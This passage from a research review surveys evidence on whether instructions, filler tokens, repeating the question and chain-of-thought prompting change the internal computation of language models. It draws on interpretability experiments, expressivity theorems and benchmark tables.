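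Gurnee and colleagues repeated the experiment with the J-lens and found that it works for calculations too. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", and then "seven" in later ones. In the last few layers it showed the rest of the word.

Mentioning a concept could explain part of the effect. Gurnee and colleagues found that a mention alone can activate a concept almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it. Lindsey had tried sentences such as "I often think about aquariums" and found little difference between the positive and negative versions, but the word itself could still have had a strong effect in both. Comparing "think about" with "don't think about" avoids this problem because both prompts contain the word. The arithmetic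 is also harder to explain by mention alone, because neither "nine" nor "seven" is in the prompt.

### Replications and a stricter test

Other researchers have found the effect outside Anthropic's models. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) reports a version of it in a model that processes both images and text. The prompt told the model to write "This is a photo of a …" with the name of the object in the picture, and either to imagine a different object or not to think about that other object. In layers 37 to 61, the model represented 95% to 99% of the other objects more strongly when told to imagine them than when told not to think about them. For objects that neither instruction mentioned, the proportion was 35% to 59%, about what chance would produce.

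*The Elephant in the Question* (2026) used models that generate both text and images, and turned activations from the copied sentence into pictures. Some pictures showed the object the model had been told to think about, and almost none did without the instruction. In the model Show-o2, 97 of the 105 successful readings came from the word "the". The other model, HunyuanImage-3.0, often rewrote the sentence it was supposed to copy, and gave only 13 successful readings.

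In the broadest replication so far, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) found that almost every model they tested made a named concept easier to detect when told to think about it. When the models were told not to think about it, the concept was as hard to detect as if it had never been mentioned. Gurnee and colleagues found instead that telling a model to ignore a concept still left the concept more active than not mentioning it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this to people trying not to think of a white bear.

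A stricter test gave much weaker results. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) adapted a neuroscience method in which people watch a measurement of their own brain activity and try to change it. The researchers calculated a score from a model's activations, showed it to the model after every turn and asked the model to raise or lower it. They tested 42 such scores, most of which had no obvious connection with the meaning of the text. One, for example, measured how sharply the activations changed direction from token to token.

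When models could write any sentence, Gemma-4-31B moved its own score by 24 points on a 100-point scale. But its sentences moved other models' scores by similar amounts, so it had probably learned from the feedback which sentences scored well. Baldelli and colleagues then fixed the sentence, so that a model could change its score only by processing the same words differently. They repeated this for 30 turns and compared the results with sessions in which the scores were random. Seven of the ten models showed no control, and the other three separated their "raise" and "lower" scores by at most two points. Telling the models how the score worked rarely helped.

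The ten models were fairly small, with 9 to 32 billion parameters, and larger ones might do better. In the aquarium experiments, the instruction named aquariums, a concept that the model had learned to represent. The direction of the activations is instead a property of the computation, and describing it gave the models little control over it. An instruction to "process this at a deeper level" also refers to a property of the computation, so there is little reason to expect a model to follow it literally.

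### Why this is not yet deeper problem-solving

The aquarium experiment is the clearest case of an instruction changing a model's internal states without changing the text it wrote. But the model only had to copy a sentence, and representing aquariums didn't help it do that.

The silent arithmetic comes closer, since the model had to calculate a result. But models can take several steps in one forward pass without being told to think. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens's top result was 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. The instruction in the copying experiment determined what the model calculated and when, but there is no sign that it allowed a longer calculation than a plain question would have.

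Such instructions might still help with harder problems, because models use these representations to reason. When asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Claude represents "spider" internally and answers "8". When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", it answered "6". Across 50 such questions, this kind of replacement changed Sonnet 4.5's answer to the corresponding one 70% of the time. Anthropic also reports that when the researchers removed the most active of these representations throughout the text, Claude still wrote fluently, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to almost zero. So if a model answers wrongly because it hasn't represented an intermediate fact in this way, an instruction that gets it to do so could correct the answer.

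To find out whether such an instruction improves a model's answers, researchers would have to ask the same hard questions with and without it and count the correct answers. The copying experiments measured activations instead. They also gave the model a sentence's worth of extra token positions for unwritten computation, and those positions might improve its answers even without the instruction.

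## Adding filler tokens or repeating the question

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, can improve a model's answer when they are placed between the question and the answer, even though they mean nothing. This is the strongest evidence that a prompt can get a model to do extra computation without writing out its reasoning. But the gains vary with the model, the task and the kind of filler, and filler placed before the question, where structured prompts usually go, helps little or not at all.

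### More room but no more depth

Suppose 100 dots follow the question about The Origin of Species. Each dot gets its own column of vectors, one per layer, which can draw on the whole question through attention. Representing a dot takes very little of this capacity, so the network could use the rest to work on the question. The final position can then read the results through attention.

These columns run side by side, so the longest chain of dependent steps stays almost the same, as it does with any other text added to a prompt. This is also true if the model generates the dots itself, because a dot that was certain to come next contains no new information. In a written calculation, by contrast, each token depends on what the network has just computed.

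Sachan (2023), in *LLMs Are (Mostly) Not Helped by Filler Tokens*, illustrates the difference with the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 84 and 36, Euclid's method divides 84 by 36, which leaves 12, and then divides 36 by 12, which leaves nothing, so the answer is 12. Each division needs the remainder from the one before. With enough positions, a model could instead test many possible divisors at once and choose the largest that divides both numbers, which takes more computation but fewer serial steps.

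Extra positions also help with problems that involve many combinations. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) used a puzzle called 3SUM, which asks whether any three items in a list add up to zero. In this version, each item is a short string of digits, and the solver adds each column without carrying. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the answer is yes, because 10, 73 and 27 add up to 00. A layer of attention compares positions two at a time, so it can't easily check every group of three. With filler, one dot can hold the sum of 73 and 27, which is 90, and the next layer can look for an item that brings the total to 00. The number of pairs to store grows from six for a list of four items to 66 for a list of 12.

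*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) analyses how filler tokens affect what transformers of fixed depth, with slightly idealised attention, can solve. It proves that if the number of filler tokens can grow as any fixed power of the question's length, these transformers can solve exactly the problems that constant-depth threshold circuits can solve. Earlier work had shown only that they can't solve more. For a question of *n* tokens, the proof uses *n*ᵏ filler tokens, one for every combination of *k* positions. With ten tokens and combinations of three, that is 1,000 filler tokens.

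London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, reached a similar result by building a circuit out of filler. Each filler token represents a gate or a wire, and two transformer layers compute one level of the circuit. The first layer copies values along the wires, and the second combines them at the gates. They stress that filler adds parallel work and doesn't help with problems that need more serial steps. They also proved that for a transformer of any given depth, some deeper one can solve problems it can't, even if both have filler.

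In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) found that, in theory, the problems a transformer can solve with enough filler depend mainly on its depth and the precision of its numbers. The type of attention and the width of the vectors make little difference.

Without filler, however, the type of attention can matter a great deal, and one very restrictive type limits even what filler can do. The standard example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. London and Kanade found that two-layer transformers could learn parity with filler and apparently couldn't without it. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) covers models in which each head attends to a single position. To compute parity, these models need more filler tokens than any fixed power of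 the input's length, but with a written chain of thought they need only about as many tokens as the input has. The results are compatible because ordinary attention can average over many positions, which gives a model a way to count.

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but a model trained on ordinary text may never have learned to use a row of dots in this way.

### From no benefit to a clear one

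The first tests on commercial models found almost no benefit. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether written reasoning helps only by giving a model more computation. They replaced the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter chat model with dots on eight multiple-choice tests, trying various lengths up to that of the longest chain of thought for each question. Accuracy didn't rise on any test, and it fell slightly on some.

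Sachan had models write unrelated text, such as "a b c d e", before they answered. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 didn't benefit. GPT-4 improved a lot on some tasks and not at all on others.

A reader of Sachan's post suggested that such strange text might free GPT-4 from habits learned in chat training. As a quick test, the reader asked GPT-3.5 for a poem that doesn't rhyme. It succeeded in one of six attempts, but in four of five when about 30 lines of repeated "a"s came before the request. Eleven poems are weak evidence, and Sachan doubted the explanation. The model couldn't have used the positions of the "a"s to work on the request, because they came before it. So if the effect is real, meaningless text can change a model's behaviour without providing extra computation for the request.

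A model can learn to use filler during training. Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Think Before You Speak*, inserted a special pause token during both pre-training and later training. With pauses, a one-billion-parameter model improved on eight tasks, gaining 18 points on a reading test but only one point on grade-school mathematics.

Pfau and colleagues trained a small four-layer transformer on 3SUM. It learned the puzzle for lists of six items with or without filler. For lists of 12, it reached 100% accuracy with filler but only 66% without, close to guessing, even though they trained the version without filler five times as long.

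To learn to use the dots, the model needed training data in which half the examples contained dots and the other half contained a written solution listing the sum of every pair. These sums don't depend on one another, so a model can learn to compute them all at once while processing the dots. When Pfau and colleagues used only examples with dots, accuracy on lists of 14 items stayed at about 71%. Written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones didn't help either. People's written reasoning is mostly serial in this way, which may be why the models of 2023 hadn't learned to use filler tokens from ordinary text.

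Some evidence by 2025 suggested that models could use filler without special training. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) inserted spaces, dots, dashes and other tokens into questions for open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest model gained up to 12.4 percentage points, and the larger ones usually gained less. The 12.4-point gain is the best result across six kinds of filler and many lengths, so it overstates what a user could expect from any one combination. With more than 1,024 filler tokens, accuracy on multiple-choice questions usually fell to between 20% and 30%, about the same as guessing.

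In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt reported that Claude Opus 4.5, without written reasoning, solved 45% of a set of competition mathematics problems, and 51% when a sequence of counting numbers followed each problem. Repeating the problem had a similar effect. In a later post, which Brauer and colleagues cite, Greenblatt reported that 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on the three-hop questions mentioned earlier from 18% to 34%.

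### What the model computes in the filler

Greenblatt tested closed models, whose activations outsiders can't inspect. In July 2026 Brauer and colleagues found the same effect in the open models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 and looked inside them. Each prompt told the model to answer immediately and how much filler to expect, and included five solved examples with the same kind of filler. The table shows roughly the best accuracy that the researchers report for each task:

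| Task | Model | No filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozart's age at death plus 93 | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| Last letter of the capital of Haryana | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |

Kimi K2 received an easier version of the equations, so its scores on them aren't comparable with DeepSeek's. When DeepSeek had to add two facts, the counting filler corrected 135 of its 1,500 answers, but the overall gain was small, so the filler must also have made many others wrong.

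Dots, counting and the alphabet all helped by similar amounts. Scrambled numbers or letters helped less, and accuracy with them was about ten points lower on the task with one fact. Very long filler began to reduce accuracy. The effect wasn't universal. A large Qwen 3 model gained four points on the letter task but nothing on addition. Filler before the question didn't help on any task.

The largest gain came on the equations, which is surprising because they must be solved in a chain of steps, and filler can't lengthen the chain that fits into a forward pass. In one example, *bec* is 50, *cad* is 2*bec* − 21, and the question asks for 2*cad* − 29, so the model has to get from 50 to 100, 79, 158 and then 129. But DeepSeek V3 has about 60 layers and this chain has only four steps, so depth may not have been the limit. The question also comes after the equations, so without filler, the model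 has only the last few positions in which to use the information about which variable it needs. Filler gives it dozens of positions in which to look up values and filter out irrelevant equations in parallel.

The attention weights fit this account. Without filler, the position where the model answers places up to 15.8% of its attention on the question at layer 40 of DeepSeek V3. With filler, it places only 3% to 4% on the question and 13% to 18% on the filler. The filler positions attend to the question and to one another. Information that went directly from the question to the answer now mostly passes through the filler.

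Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to examine the filler positions. In problems like adding the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6), the first number usually appeared at early filler positions and the second at later ones. When the model was right, the sum, here 80, appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it was wrong, the two numbers were usually still there without the sum, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

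This shows that the filler positions contain the numbers, but the model might not use them. To test this, the researchers ran DeepSeek V3 on pairs of questions, such as two that add the same number to different people's ages at death. They copied the stored keys and values at the filler positions from the first question's run into the second's and changed nothing else. With 100 dots, the first question's answer rose on average from 96th to 11th place in the second run's ranking of likely tokens. In 13% of the pairs, the model answered the second question with the first question's answer.

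They got a similar result for the equations, where the model calculates the values instead of recalling them. The other question's answer rose from 236th to 15th place, although the model gave it outright in only 6% of the pairs. In the task with two facts, the researchers could also target one of the two numbers. Copying only the 12 filler positions where the first number was readable had 93% of the effect of copying all 53. Copying the other 41 had little effect.

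The copying experiments establish that the answer depends on the contents of the filler, and the rise in accuracy is the evidence that the filler improves the answer. The two findings are stronger together. The copying experiments alone don't show an improvement, because a model that sends its information through the filler will depend on it even if the old route worked just as well.

Brauer and colleagues also compared solving the equations immediately, after 25 dots and with written steps. When the model answers immediately, the intermediate values appear in order at the answer position, from lower layers to higher ones. With dots, they appear in the same order of layers but across many positions. With written steps, each value appears just before the model writes it. The computation with dots therefore looks more like an immediate answer spread across many positions than like a written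 derivation with the words removed. This conclusion rests on comparing averaged results for one task, and the researchers don't claim to have shown that the underlying algorithms differ.

The model's activations at the dots are fairly readable, even though the dots themselves reveal nothing. Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens, with another language model to interpret its output, and recovered the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of the cases where the model had answered correctly.

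### Extra room or different wording

Besides giving a model more room to compute, filler changes the prompt's wording, the position numbers of later tokens and the distribution of attention weights. Any of these changes might improve an answer. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, testing 13 models with 17 kinds of filler, from dots to lists of animals.

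They gave Claude Opus 4.5 four-digit multiplication and nested arithmetic problems, with ten solved examples in each prompt. Here the filler was the word "pause", repeated:

| Setup | Multiplication | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| No filler | 71.8% | 45.8% |
| Filler after the question | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| The same, without telling the model about the filler | 80.8% | 51.7% |
| Filler before the question | 73.4% | 44.2% |
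| The model writes the filler itself | 82.0% | 53.5% |

Two results favour the explanation that the model uses the filler tokens for extra computation. Adding an instruction about the filler made no real difference, so the model wasn't just responding to a hint that it should take its time. The same filler had almost no effect when it came before the question, so the odd text alone wasn't enough either.

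The results across models are more mixed. With the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler, accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | Arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | 61.0% → 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% → 22.8% | 92.0% → 95.1% |
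| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

The biggest apparent gain is misleading. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on arithmetic rose from 61.7% to 91.7%, but when asked to write the filler itself, it wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of cases. The researchers discarded those answers, so the remaining problems were probably easier. With Opus 4.5, they could prevent written reasoning by supplying the filler and the word "Answer:" themselves, but Opus 4.6 doesn't allow that.

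The content of the filler affects how the network uses the extra tokens, so fillers of the same length don't all help equally. In Qwen3-235B, random numbers and the digits of pi made multiplication worse when the prompt contained no solved examples but better when it contained ten. On a task that involved counting variables in code, a list of animals helped much more than the Fibonacci numbers. Copying activations from the animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers transferred over 90% of the difference, provided the researchers copied them within roughly the first third of the layers.

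One experiment found that filler can help without giving the model extra room to work on the question. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions in Qwen3-235B from attending to anything before them, so those positions had no information about the numbers to multiply. Counting filler still raised accuracy from 57.3% to 60.7%, compared with 60.9% without the block. The researchers suggest that filler might help in this case by redistributing attention or shifting positions.

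Filler can also make a model's answers much worse. Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of multiplications right with ten examples and no filler, but close to 0% when the filler was a list of animals, fruits or colours. It produced very long outputs instead of short answers. Any mixture with at least a quarter animal names had the same effect. Jang and colleagues found that more than 64 copies of the padding token, which software normally uses to make texts equally long, severely reduced accuracy in most of their models. *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* reports that even small amounts of stray padding lower the quality of smaller models' output and weaken their safety training.

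The evidence supports both explanations, but in different models. In DeepSeek V3, the filler positions hold intermediate results, and changing those results changes the answer, so the extra room for computation very probably accounts for much of the gain. The position test suggests the same for Opus 4.5, although nobody outside Anthropic can look for the intermediate results. In Qwen3-235B, at least part of the gain must come from something else.

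Filler tokens can also help a model with a second task. Baherwani and colleagues asked Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but reply "N/A" if the product was odd. It followed this rule for 33.5% of odd products without filler and 44.5% with it, and filler didn't reduce its multiplication accuracy. But the rule takes very little calculation, because a product is odd whenever both numbers end in an odd digit. Filler gave no significant gain on two harder rules.

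### Repeating the question

In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025), Leviathan, Kalman and Matias tested an even simpler change, sending the whole prompt twice. They asked seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek to answer without reasoning. Repetition significantly improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and never significantly worsened them. Their threshold for significance was lenient, but chance alone would have produced only three or four significant improvements and about as many significant declines.

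The proposed explanation for why repeating the question helps differs from the one for filler. No position can draw on later ones, so in the earlier example, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the vector at "it" can't reflect the word "tired". If the sentence appears twice, the second "it" comes after the first "tired", so its vector can use that word to represent the chicken.

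The results fit this explanation. On multiple-choice tests, repetition helped more when the answer options came before the question, since the model had to process the options without access to the question. In another test, the prompt contained a list of 50 names followed by a request for the 25th. Repetition raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, from 21% to 97%. Leviathan and colleagues designed this test to show the benefit, so the result is an extreme case.

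Pfau and colleagues had found something similar in a small model they trained to count the pairs of numbers in a list that add up to zero. The numbers were in code, and the key came at the end. The model got 79% of the answers right when it had to answer immediately and 94% when the coded numbers appeared again after the key. The second copy gave the model positions at which it could decode each number.

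Leviathan and colleagues also tested whether extra length alone would help. They replaced the second copy of the prompt with an equally long row of dots, and accuracy didn't improve. Brauer and colleagues later found large gains from dots in DeepSeek V3, one of the models Leviathan and colleagues had tested. Differences in setup could explain the conflicting results. Brauer and colleagues used problems with clear intermediate steps and included solved examples with filler. Leviathan and colleagues used mostly standard tests, gave no such examples and told the models that the dots were irrelevant and should be ignored.

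In theory, blank filler could do what repetition does. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer whose positions draw only on earlier ones can imitate one whose positions draw on the whole input, if it gets one block of filler per layer, each as long as the input. Each block computes one layer and draws on the whole of the previous block. Repeating the prompt adds only one such block, but each position in it already contains the right word. With blank filler, the model would first have to work out which part of the question each position should handle.

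Repetition helps little when a model writes out its reasoning. When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, repeating the question improved results in five of 28 comparisons, worsened them in one and made no significant difference in the other 22. They point out that written reasoning often begins by restating the question, which has much the same effect. Repetition takes little extra time because the software processes the whole prompt in parallel. In these tests it didn't make answers longer, and it caused a noticeable delay only when the Claude models received very long requests.

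### What this means for structured prompts

A structured prompt placed before a question adds hundreds of positions, but the model can't use them to work on a question that comes later. Brauer and colleagues and Baherwani and colleagues both tested filler before the question, and neither team found a real gain. If the contemplation prompt improves an answer when placed there, the improvement must come from what its words lead the model to do, such as writing more.

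Placed after the question, the same instruction could give the model room for more computation as well as guidance. How well this works is unknown, because the researchers used dots, numbers and lists of words, and Baherwani and colleagues say they didn't test ordinary reasoning text as filler. Almost every kind of filler helped Opus 4.5 at least a little, which is encouraging, but the collapse of Qwen3.5 shows that words that seem harmless can hurt a model's performance.

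This complicates any test of an instruction such as "think about this deeply". If adding it after a question raises a model's accuracy without any written reasoning, the cause might be the meaning of the words or the extra positions. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare the instruction with neutral filler of the same length. An instruction of four or five words adds very few positions, so a large gain would be hard to explain by the extra positions alone, but an instruction of several hundred words adds as many as the filler in these experiments.

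There is stronger evidence for repeating the question than for adding dots when a model has to answer directly. Repetition improved all seven models that Leviathan and colleagues tested, and it doesn't require solved examples or a search for the right kind of filler. It seems most useful when a prompt contains a long list or document and the question comes last. A reasoning model already generates many tokens after the question, and unlike dots, those tokens can carry the result of one step into the next.

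## What chain-of-thought prompting adds

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate results before its answer. Each written result goes back into the bottom of the network as input, which can give an ordinary transformer more serial steps before it answers. Rewording the question, steering attention and adding filler tokens cannot add serial steps.

Suppose a bakery fills 17 trays with 24 rolls each, sells 268 rolls and packs the rest into bags of four. To find the number of bags, a model has to work out 17 × 24 = 408, then 408 − 268 = 140, then 140 ÷ 4 = 35. Each operation after the first needs the previous result.

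Under direct prompting, the model has to produce "35" immediately after the question. In a 32-layer model like Llama 3.1 8B, all three operations have to fit into those layers. If the model has computed 408 by layer 20, only 12 layers remain for the subtraction and the division. The layers that learned to subtract may come before layer 20, and the result can't go back to them. Models fail on two-hop questions for a similar reason when they identify the singer too late to look up the singer's mother.

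With a chain of thought, the model first writes "17 × 24 =" and uses all 32 layers to predict "408". In the next pass, the embedding of "408" enters the first layer. Once the model has written "408 − 268 =", attention can fetch 408 from the text in an early layer, which leaves most of the layers for the subtraction. Later passes can fetch the result, 140, in the same way, so no single pass has to do more than one operation.

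Researchers have found attention heads that do this fetching. Pan and colleagues describe a 2024 study of "iteration heads", which attend to results the model has already written and carry them forward. In a counting task, for example, an iteration head attends to "Step 4" when the model is about to write "Step 5".

Writing a result down also gives later steps a definite number to work from. Before sampling, the network might give "408" a probability of 0.8 and "398" a probability of 0.1, but only one of them goes into the text. If it is the wrong number, later steps start from the error.

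Multiplying the number of generated tokens by the number of layers gives a rough ceiling on the serial computation. The bakery calculation takes perhaps 25 tokens, which allows up to 25 × 32 = 800 consecutive layer steps, while a one-token answer allows 32. A real solution uses far fewer, since many tokens, such as "the", carry no new result. The model's opaque serial depth stays the same because the chain passes through readable text.

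### How much the written steps add in theory

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how the problems a transformer can solve depend on the number of tokens it generates first. Leaving out logarithmic factors, part of their result is:

TIME(*t*) ⊆ CoT(*t*) ⊆ TIME(*t*² + *n*²)

Here *n* is the length of the question and *t* is the number of tokens generated before the answer. CoT(*t*) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with *t* such tokens, and TIME(*t*) is the set a simple computer can solve in about *t* steps. The left half means that a suitable transformer can carry out *t* steps of an ordinary algorithm by writing about *t* tokens. The tokens can't add vastly more than that, because the right half means that an ordinary computer could reproduce the transformer's work in roughly the square of the time.

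The effect depends on how fast the number of tokens grows with the question. The examples in the table ignore constant factors:

| Growth in generated tokens | Example for a 1,000-token question | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only what constant-depth threshold circuits can solve |
| Logarithmic | 10 | At most slightly more |
| Linear | 1,000 | Any task that needs only a fixed number of states, such as following a ball under five shuffled cups |
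| Any fixed power | 1,000,000 (the square) | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

Merrill and Sabharwal couldn't find a concrete problem that a logarithmic number of tokens would help solve. They add that the last row is probably impractical for a large model. The proofs assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified architecture, and the claim that linear steps add a new ability depends on standard conjectures in complexity theory.

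In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that a transformer that writes *T* tokens can compute anything a circuit with *T* gates can. Each token can record the output of one gate, which the transformer can then use to compute later tokens.

They also trained small transformers on several tasks, one of which amounts to tracking five cups through a series of shuffles. Without written steps, the models' accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as picking one of the five cups at random. Models that wrote down the arrangement after each shuffle could solve the task.

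Li, Liu and colleagues also tested whether the second group did better because written solutions contain more information to learn from. They trained a third group to predict the same intermediate arrangements but didn't let the models write them down and use them. These models still did badly at the cup task, though they did reasonably well at adding numbers modulo 7, which a network can do in parallel. The written steps therefore helped because the models could compute with them, and the extra information in training doesn't explain the second group's advantage.

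He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested models on a similar problem, tracking an object with 60 possible orientations through a series of rotations. In a single pass, without written steps, two-layer models could track about eight rotations, four-layer models about 30 and eight-layer models about 110. Four-layer models that wrote down every intermediate orientation solved every length tested, up to 128. But when the researchers trained models to write down only some of the orientations, accuracy stayed at the level of guessing. Leaving out steps can therefore remove the whole benefit, at least in models this small.

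Trained models don't always achieve what these theorems allow. In the Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), William Tong and Ege Çakar report experiments on a dataset of over 23 million logic statements. Written reasoning helped when a task contained many varied problems that took a few steps each. When the problems were similar and needed long chains of reasoning, models that answered directly did better, by as much as 50 percentage points. The theorems might suggest the opposite. Tong and Çakar suggest that a long chain of thought dilutes the information the model needs.

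### A prompt as a program

A prompt can also supply the procedure that the written steps carry out. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed a single transformer of fixed size and proved that, for every function a computer can calculate, some prompt makes this transformer calculate it.

The prompt is a program in a tiny language. Its instructions move a marker along one of two tapes, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction depending on the digit under the marker, or stop. The transformer writes a record of each instruction it carries out and uses these records to determine the current state of the tapes. A task that takes an ordinary computer *t* steps takes the transformer about *t* · log *t* written steps.

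This result doesn't show that the right prompt can make a language model think as deeply as the user wants. The transformer does its work in the tokens it generates, and Qiu and colleagues point out that it needs them. They also designed its weights for this purpose, whereas a language model learns to follow instructions from ordinary text and does so imperfectly. Finally, their prompt spells out a complete method for the problem, while the contemplation prompt gives only a general way of working.

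### Where the gains are

Chain-of-thought prompting is older than most of this theory. In 2021, Maxwell Nye and colleagues had models write intermediate calculations on a "scratchpad". In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues put a few worked examples with written reasoning into the prompt, and the model imitated them. That same year, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that the instruction "Let's think step by step" could work without examples.

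In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) investigated which tasks benefit from chain-of-thought prompting. They searched 4,642 conference papers and found 110 that compared it with direct prompting. Accuracy rose by an average of 14.2 points on symbol manipulation tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On other tasks, average accuracy rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%.

Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. The gain was as large as 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, but there was little or no gain on common-sense questions, such as where on a river someone could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, up to 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the response.

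This roughly fits the mechanism. A calculation has intermediate results that later steps need, while the river question mostly requires the model to think of a waterfall. Sprague and colleagues also separated planning a solution, such as turning a story into equations, from carrying it out. Chain-of-thought prompting helped mainly with carrying it out, and handing the equations to a separate solver program worked better still. But the number of steps doesn't fully explain the results, since the prompting gave no overall gain on a dataset of questions that require several facts in a row.

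Writing out the reasoning sometimes makes answers worse. Pan and colleagues cite a study in which chain-of-thought prompting substantially lowered models' accuracy on puzzles that people also do worse on when they deliberate.

Reasoning models complicate this picture. Many let developers switch the written reasoning on and off, so the same model can be tested with and without it. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) reports that a benchmark built for this purpose contains 72 domains in which thinking gives little or no benefit, including simple factual retrieval. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models on manipulating individual characters. With one worked example in the prompt, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B did better with thinking switched off. For Google's Gemma4-31B, the setting made almost no difference on four tasks that were already easy for it. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested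 questions about what other people know or believe, and found that reasoning models beat their ordinary counterparts on one benchmark but lost to them in every pairing on another.

The main exception concerns factual knowledge. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) compared models with thinking on and off, using two sets of factual questions. FRAMES requires combining several facts, while SimpleQA asks for single ones:

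| Model | SimpleQA, off → on | FRAMES, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 14.6% → 64.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 22.0% → 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 16.9% → 32.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 50.4% → 52.8% |

Much of GPT-5's large gain on FRAMES may come from a greater willingness to answer. With thinking off (at its "minimal" setting), GPT-5 answered 14.6% of the questions correctly and 10.4% falsely, so it apparently left about three quarters unanswered. With thinking on, it left only about a fifth unanswered. Its false answers rose by five points, far less than its correct ones, so it must have found many right answers that it hadn't given before. On SimpleQA, its false answers fell from 24.5% to 14.9% with thinking on. Written reasoning can therefore help some models recall facts, perhaps by letting them write down and compare possible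 answers, though Claude Sonnet 4 gained little.

### Whether the content of the steps matters

According to a rival account, whether the model writes out steps matters more than what the steps contain. Li, Liu and colleagues cite two studies from 2022 that support this, in which chain-of-thought prompting still helped when the worked examples contained incorrect reasoning. Pan and colleagues conclude from this and later research that the relevance and order of the examples matter more than whether their reasoning is valid. The gains from filler tokens also support the rival account, since dots have no content.

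However, a mistake in an example need not carry over to the model's own working. An example about apples with a wrong subtraction still shows the model that it should write one step per line and finish with the answer. The model can then solve the bakery problem with correct steps. To test whether the content of the model's steps matters, researchers have to change the steps the model itself has written.

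von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, did this with nine open reasoning models. They chose mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine could solve and interrupted the models' written reasoning at five points. They inserted an error, an invented mathematical fact, random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia or the beginning of an unrelated chain of thought. Then they let the models continue. The models nearly always recovered, although early interruptions did more damage than late ones.

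The models often responded to the nonsense with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" and redid the work, and in some settings the interruption made their reasoning more than 200% longer. A model that writes hundreds of tokens to repair a step is using the content of its chain. In another test, von Recum and colleagues paraphrased the reasoning up to a certain point without changing its meaning. The paraphrases removed many expressions of doubt, and accuracy fell. So wording matters as well as meaning, at least for models trained to reason in a particular style.

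The contemplation prompt asks for the same expressions of doubt, but these models learned to use them in training. According to earlier studies that von Recum and colleagues cite, ordinary models often change right answers to wrong ones when they try to correct themselves without outside help.

Removing a single step isn't a good test either. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that models could still reach the right answer after researchers deleted or altered an important step, because the rest of the chain contained the same information. For example, if a model has written "140 rolls are left" in three places, it can still use the other two after one is deleted.

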